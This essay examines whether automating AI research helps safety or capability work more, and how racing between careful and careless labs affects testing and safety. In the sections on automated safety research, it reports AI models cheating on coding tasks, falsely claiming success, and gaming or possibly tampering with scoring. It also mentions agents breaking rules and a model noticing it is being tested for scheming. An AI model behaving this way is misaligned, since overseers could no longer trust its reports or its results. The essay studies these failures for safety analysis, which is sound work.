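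If AI does the same share of both kinds of work, each lab keeps its old balance between safety and capability research. The ratio between the labs is still ten, although the difference in safety effort grows to 124. So unequal automation endangers everyone, but it does not by itself favour the careful lab.

The ratio between the labs changes if one automates a larger share of its safety work. Suppose the careful lab builds better automatic tests, so that AI can do 80% of its safety work while the careless lab stays at 60%. The careful lab then does the safety work of 83 people and the careless lab does the work of 5, a ratio of 18. AI would then have amplified the difference between them. This is plausible because a lab with 20 safety researchers can spare a few to build tools, while a lab with 2 probably can't.

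Faster AI alone would not let safety research catch up with capability research. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, capability research would go 10 times as fast and safety research only 2.5 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model of AI research, between how much AI gets done on the tasks it can do and how many tasks it can do. For safety research in this example, the number of tasks AI can do matters far more, since people would spend 93% of their remaining time on work that AI can't do.

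A lab could also restore its old balance by moving people from capability research to safety. The careful lab would need to move about 23 of its 100 researchers, bringing its safety staff to about 43, while the careless lab would need to move only 4. The careful lab would therefore take far more people off capability research, which matters if it is racing its rivals.

The example leaves out computing power, which could change the result considerably. In Greenblatt's formula, used earlier, multiplying researcher output by 6.9 makes research only 2.9 times as fast if a lab has no more chips than before. If safety research needed hardly any compute, it would still go 2.3 times as fast, so its pace relative to capability research would fall by only a fifth instead of two-thirds. If AI could also do 90% of safety work, safety research would speed up more than capability research.

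### Why safety work may be harder to automate

Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. They change how they train a model, run it on a benchmark and see whether the score rises. Safety researchers need to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful once people rely on it, and nobody can safely find out by trying. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that they must therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system.

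Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. An AI trained on human approval may learn to produce work that looks right to its reviewers. Its remaining mistakes will then tend to be the ones they are worst at noticing. It may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. One of the researchers' examples is an agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see that it is being tested for scheming.

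A lab can draw a wrong conclusion from correct results if its tests share a blind spot, as an AI coder and an AI reviewer can. If three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1% when they fail for unrelated reasons, but could be as high as 10% when they share a flaw. Running thousands more experiments with the same flaw would make the lab more confident in its conclusion without making the conclusion more reliable.

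Scientists have often recovered from shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it. But a lab that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts this with capability research, where researchers can fail, look at the results and try again, and a company can eventually check their work against its revenue.

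These arguments apply most strongly to the overall judgement that a system is safe, and much less to the thousands of smaller tasks that lead up to it.

### Why it may be easier

Much safety research is ordinary technical work. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that alignment researchers, like other software and machine-learning engineers, write and debug complicated code, run experiments and look for good training data. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, need many varied attacks. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have to examine far more of its internal activity than they could read. AI agents can do this work around the clock, and much of it takes far less compute than training a leading model.

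However, OpenAI says that some alignment research depends on leading models and significant compute, which outside researchers often lack. Chan and colleagues observe that AI agents leave detailed logs, and that a company can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept. This makes agents easier to supervise, but it only helps if a lab uses it. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who save time through automation could spend it on capabilities instead of oversight.

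Carlsmith proposes starting with the safety research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof, using AI to do a great deal of it, and then using the results to automate the rest more safely. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be checked this way. They also point to dishonesty in current models. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts.

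Capability research has open-ended parts as well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do such research on their own. But in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve a language model after its initial training, agents beat expert human teams on some narrow targets with far less compute. More capable agents also broke the rules more often. So neither field can be fully automated yet, and which one automation speeds up more depends on how much of each consists of tasks that can be scored reliably.

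### What automated safety researchers have done so far

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the alignment research problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak teacher's score and the score the strong model would get if it learned from correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

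Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of it within five days, for about $18,000. The agents made faster progress when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, an agent could change one answer and see whether its score rose to work out the correct answer. The best method still worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it, but another strong method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect this was because they adapted the method badly.

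Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small models out of ten bad habits, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Five agents worked on each habit for up to 48 hours. The best method for each habit closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, without significantly lowering the model's scores on three tests of general ability. For all ten habits, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

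Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents found a better method for all seven habits that the researchers tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Still, it shows how cheap such a search has become, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

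The most relevant experiment for a lab used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on this kind of audit, which may have inflated the result. The audit covered only the ten habits, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks.

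Both teams got large gains on problems for which people had already defined a score. The experiments suggest that k can be high for such problems, but they give little evidence about p, the share of safety research that can be scored this way. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck. Cheating by the agents adds to that work. Chen and colleagues caught it in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, and warn that a researcher AI that tried harder to avoid detection could tamper with the scoring.

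Automated research may also be slower on harder problems. Chen's agents could try an idea in about 30 minutes on a single chip. A failure that appears only when a model works alone for days would take far longer to study, so Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

Nobody has published a direct comparison. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams, and recommend that companies find out. The simplest way would be to ask both kinds of team the same survey questions, though people are bad at judging their own speed-up. A better way would be to compare people working with and without AI on matched safety and capability tasks. Until a lab does this, the 60% and 90% in the example are guesses. AI probably speeds up capability research more than safety research on the hardest and most important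 judgements, but it's quite possible that safety research gains as much on everything else.

Safety research might fall short even if automation speeds it up as much as capability research. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### Do published findings help careless labs?

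A careless lab can use safety research done elsewhere. Both research teams released their code, and Chen's agents worked on models from several companies, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Z.ai's GLM. So Anthropic's researchers have already tested ways to make these companies' models safer, and the companies could pick up the work cheaply. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost under $1,000, plus chips.

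Sharing safety findings could narrow the gap a good deal. In the example, before AI, the careful lab did the safety work of 20 people and the careless lab did the work of 2. If the careless lab could use a fifth of what the careful lab learned, it would gain the equivalent of 4 people's work, and the ratio between them would fall from 10 to 3.3. If AI then multiplies both labs' safety work by 2.3 and the careless lab still uses a fifth of the careful lab's findings, the ratio stays at 3.3.

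But the careless lab's two safety researchers may not be able to keep up with more findings. If they can still adopt only 4 people's worth, their lab ends up with about 9 in total, against 47 at the careful lab, and the ratio rises to 5.4. The failed attempt to use a new method on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that adopting a finding takes real work even at the lab that discovered it.

Cost and skill only partly explain why labs are slow to adopt safety measures. A company has a commercial reason to fix faults that its customers notice, such as made-up facts, but less reason to monitor its internal research agents, which customers never see. Some safety measures also slow down developers or make a model refuse harmless requests. A lab that doesn't test for deception won't know that it needs a remedy.

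Careful labs may also hold back some of what they know, because monitoring methods can reveal how a lab does its research and details of a safeguard can help attackers get past it. Anthropic's limits on Claude's help with building language models might also make Claude less useful to a rival that wants to copy Chen's experiment, because safety training uses many of the same techniques as capability training.

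Published safety research can also speed up capabilities. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. A better way to train a strong model with a weaker teacher could be just as useful commercially. A careless lab might adopt such a method quickly because it improves the model, but ignore the tests that came with it.

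The safety measures that careless labs adopt matter to everyone, because people who want to misuse AI can choose the model that is easiest to misuse. FAR.AI's *AI in 2025* concludes that for many risks, "we're only as safe as the least safe model". According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company's charter includes the goal of making safety a universal practice backed by law. Publishing code makes safety measures easier to adopt, but a lab with two safety researchers would still need to hire people who can use the code.

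## Does faster research penalise the lab that takes more care?

Care takes time as well as people and chips. Suppose a lab takes twelve weeks to develop a model and then spends four weeks testing it before anyone builds on it. A careless rival skips the testing and starts on its next model straight away. The table shows what happens if AI makes research five times as fast, depending on how much it also speeds up testing.

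| | Weeks of research | Weeks of testing | Progress lost to testing, in weeks at the old pace | Careless lab's speed relative to the careful lab's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Testing takes as long as before | 2.4 | 4 | 20 | 2.67 |
| AI halves testing time | 2.4 | 2 | 10 | 1.83 |
| Testing also goes five times as fast | 2.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.33 |

As research speeds up, a lab that takes more care falls further behind unless testing speeds up as much. Some testing is hard to speed up because some failures take days to appear and people don't read faster when agents write more.

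The example assumes that research stops during the test. If half the research continues, the lab loses half as much progress. Testing an AI before internal use delays research more than testing it before sale, because the lab can't use the AI to do its next round of research until the test ends.

The progress a lab gives up by waiting could also rise steeply within a short period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Because better AI speeds up research, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A month's pause near the end therefore gives up as much progress as five months near the beginning. But Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three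 months, so tests are most valuable when pausing for them gives up the most progress.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

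Teams can gain more by cutting corners when the maximum, µ, is small, because a weaker team can then easily overtake a stronger one by taking more risk. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind a rival winning, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

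Suppose that there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

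If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. It can afford a safety level of

s = lead / e

again up to 1. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.3. If it took more care, the runner-up could win by dropping all precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

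| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win while keeping all its precautions, and the gap between the top two is usually smaller. Information about rivals' progress adds to the danger because a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to cut safety.

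All teams in this model dislike disaster equally, so they differ in care only because they differ in capability or in what they know. Real labs also differ in culture, and a lab that values safety for its own sake might keep its standards even if that meant losing its lead. Teams in the model also choose only once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down.

### What acceleration does to the leader's choice

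*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of developing powerful AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If AI makes development easier but leaves safety as hard as before, µ falls. When two teams know each other's capability and e is 1, lowering µ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

The cost of testing can be added to the formula for the leader's safety. If a given amount of care costs w times as much progress as before, the leader can afford

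s = lead / (e × w)

If research becomes five times as fast and testing twice as fast, w is 2.5. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead has to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.24. To stay as careful as before, it would need a lead 2.5 times as large. If AI instead halves the lead, safety drops to 0.12.

AI could do either, but the short lag between the leaders and the best open-weight models suggests that catching up is still fairly easy.

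An experiment gives some evidence that people take more risk when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people for a game in which safe development moved a player forward one step a round and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate reward but made a setback more likely if the player won or tied.

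Players were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. If both players had just played safe, being ahead made a player less likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was weak (p = 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another). The researchers looked for these patterns only after both of their planned hypotheses had failed, including the prediction that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. If labs behave similarly, their rivals' actions may influence them more than warnings about danger do.

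### When would rivals slow down together?

In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months. A rule that set the same research share for all of them would stretch that to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If every lab instead spent a quarter of its computing power on safety and kept racing, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the labs' desire to win high enough to make them race at that speed. The reason the labs race is more informative than the numbers. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the damage its speed might cause. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than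 it would under a rule that applied to all of them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms might slow down without a rule requiring it. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, both firms racing is no longer stable. The leader then advances to a point it chooses and pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps racing.

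Faster safety progress makes such restraint more likely. Hidden progress makes it less likely, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Acceleration makes this problem worse. If research goes five times as fast and a rival takes a month to notice that a firm has sped up, the firm will have made what used to be five months' progress in that month.

In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, or if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. Even with faster news, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

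Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model couldn't respond to one another. When labs can respond, learning that a rival has slowed down gives a lab a reason to slow down too, even though learning how capable the rival is gives it a reason to cut corners. So labs would do better to share proof of their tests and pauses than details of their progress, though an observer may need both to verify a pause.

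### Does a lead of a few months grow?

A lab's lead can stay the same in months and still grow in capability. Suppose a second lab follows the path in Gan's model exactly two months behind the first, in chips as well as models. After four months, the leader is ahead by about 3% of the distance from automated engineering to superhuman science. When the leader reaches superhuman science, it is ahead by 40% of that distance.

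Researchers at Forethought have argued that AI might set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which better AI software helps produce still better software without more chips. A lab with a two-month lead could then be far more capable than its rivals. But this feedback would slow because experiments need computing power and easy ideas run out. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace.

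The lead in months grows only if something else helps the leader, such as revenue that buys more chips or a decision to stop selling its best models to rivals. It shrinks if rivals copy the leader's methods. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real labs publish late and keep much of their work secret, so open-source releases would have a weaker effect.

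A careful leader can use its lead for testing. In the twelve-week example, a careless rival gains four weeks on it during each test, so an eight-week lead allows two tests before the rival catches up. Before AI, those two rounds of research and testing take 32 weeks. If AI makes research five times faster but doesn't speed up testing, they take less than 13 weeks, so the leader loses its lead sooner.

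A careless leader could use its lead the same way but may see no reason to. The further ahead its models get, the less the other labs' care matters, because their models are much weaker. Whether compounding makes the world safer therefore depends heavily on which lab is ahead when it starts.

### Can care pay for itself?

Some people doubt that care slows a lab down. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that slower AI development is smoother and ends up faster. DORA's survey lends this some support, since many teams combined fast delivery with few failures. But faster research weakens the argument that testing saves time on repairs. Suppose an untested fault has a 30% chance of forcing a lab to redo 20 weeks' work. The expected loss is six weeks, so a four-week test saves time on average. If AI makes research five times as fast but only halves the time testing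 takes, redoing the work takes four weeks and the expected loss is 1.2 weeks, which is less than the two weeks needed for the test.

Failures that AI can't quickly repair are a better reason for care. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because of an incident in July, and that in September its chief executive, Altman, said the company would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do.

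Customers can also punish carelessness if they find out about it. In an earlier race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but risk setbacks. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) added a chance that the public finds out and stops buying from them. In a simplified version, a careful and a careless lab share the market in proportion to their speed, and the careless one loses its whole share if exposed. At 1.33 times its rival's speed, the careless lab gets 57% of the market, and a 12.5% chance of exposure reduces its expected share to 50%. At 2.67 times the speed, it gets 73%, and the chance of exposure has to be 31% to have the same effect.

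Faults in a lab's internal research are the least likely to be exposed, because customers never see that research. Customers will probably give more work to an agent they trust, but that rewards dependable products more than careful research. Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made a similar point about GPT-6 Astra, from the rival lab OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), they saw a worrying decline in how transparent its reasoning was, and warned that competition may weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency.

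Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that the labour market rewards care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" would raise standards at other labs, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the story. The approach also works only for practices that recruits have heard of.

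Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic. The more serious objection is that Anthropic tries to lead on capability in order to lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to race on both. If even the best current standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, the gain in safety doesn't justify a faster race on capability.

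Anthropic's success at least suggests that care need not ruin a lab. It has the highest safety grade, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it in September as the company winning the AI race. But one company's success can't show whether care helped it or slowed it down.

### "We'll slow down if they do"

In 2026 the leaders of several labs said they would like to slow down if others did too. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

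In June, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies develop a coordinated way to pause AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*). In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would test models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

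The strongest call came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor, endorsed the idea within hours. But the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limits on speed would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, as well as government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

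*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one lab paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. This fits Gan's result, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who saw the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

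A lab that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to act until everyone else agrees, so these statements are weak evidence of what the labs would do. They are still useful if they are sincere. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that would stop if their rivals stopped mainly need fast, reliable proof that their rivals have stopped. Outside evaluators working inside each lab could provide that proof. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would give them access too.

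The calls don't cover many of the least careful labs. Amodei accepts that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, since projects linked to the Chinese government would otherwise pull ahead. So the time American labs have to take care depends partly on the progress of labs that have made no commitments.

Little has come of the calls so far. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race, though its audits could still make the labs safer. In November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement,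 but he said that halting development was neither feasible nor desirable.

### Keep the test or drop it

Suppose each model in the twelve-week example starts with 10 serious faults, and the four-week test raises the share of them that a lab catches from 50% to 90%. AI then makes research five times as fast but doesn't speed up testing.

| | Models a year, careful lab | Models a year, careless lab | Escaped faults, careful lab | Escaped faults, careless lab | Ratio |
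|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| Careful lab keeps the test | 8.1 | 21.7 | 8.1 | 108 | 13.3 |
| Careful lab drops the test | 21.7 | 21.7 | 108 | 108 | 1 |

If the careful lab keeps the test, the relative gap in outcomes doubles and the careless lab does most of the year's research. If the careful lab drops the test, the gap disappears, but the total number of escaped faults rises from 116 to 217. Racing can therefore widen the gap for a while and then close it, once the careful lab drops the test to avoid falling further behind.

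The labs' weaker pledges to pause suggest that this downward pull has already had some effect. It has affected promises more than measured practice, since the three leaders' average safety score barely fell between December 2025 and July 2026. The pull is probably strongest on checks that delay research and outsiders can't see, such as tests before internal use. Labs have more reason to keep checks that recruits and customers notice, or that take little time.

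A careful lab with a large lead can resist the pressure to race for longer, but the leading labs are close together, so racing is more likely to make careful labs less careful than to leave them far ahead on safety. Faster testing would reduce that pressure. If AI also sped up testing fivefold, the careful lab could keep its test and produce 16 models a year while its rival produced 22, and the ratio of escaped faults would return to 6.7.
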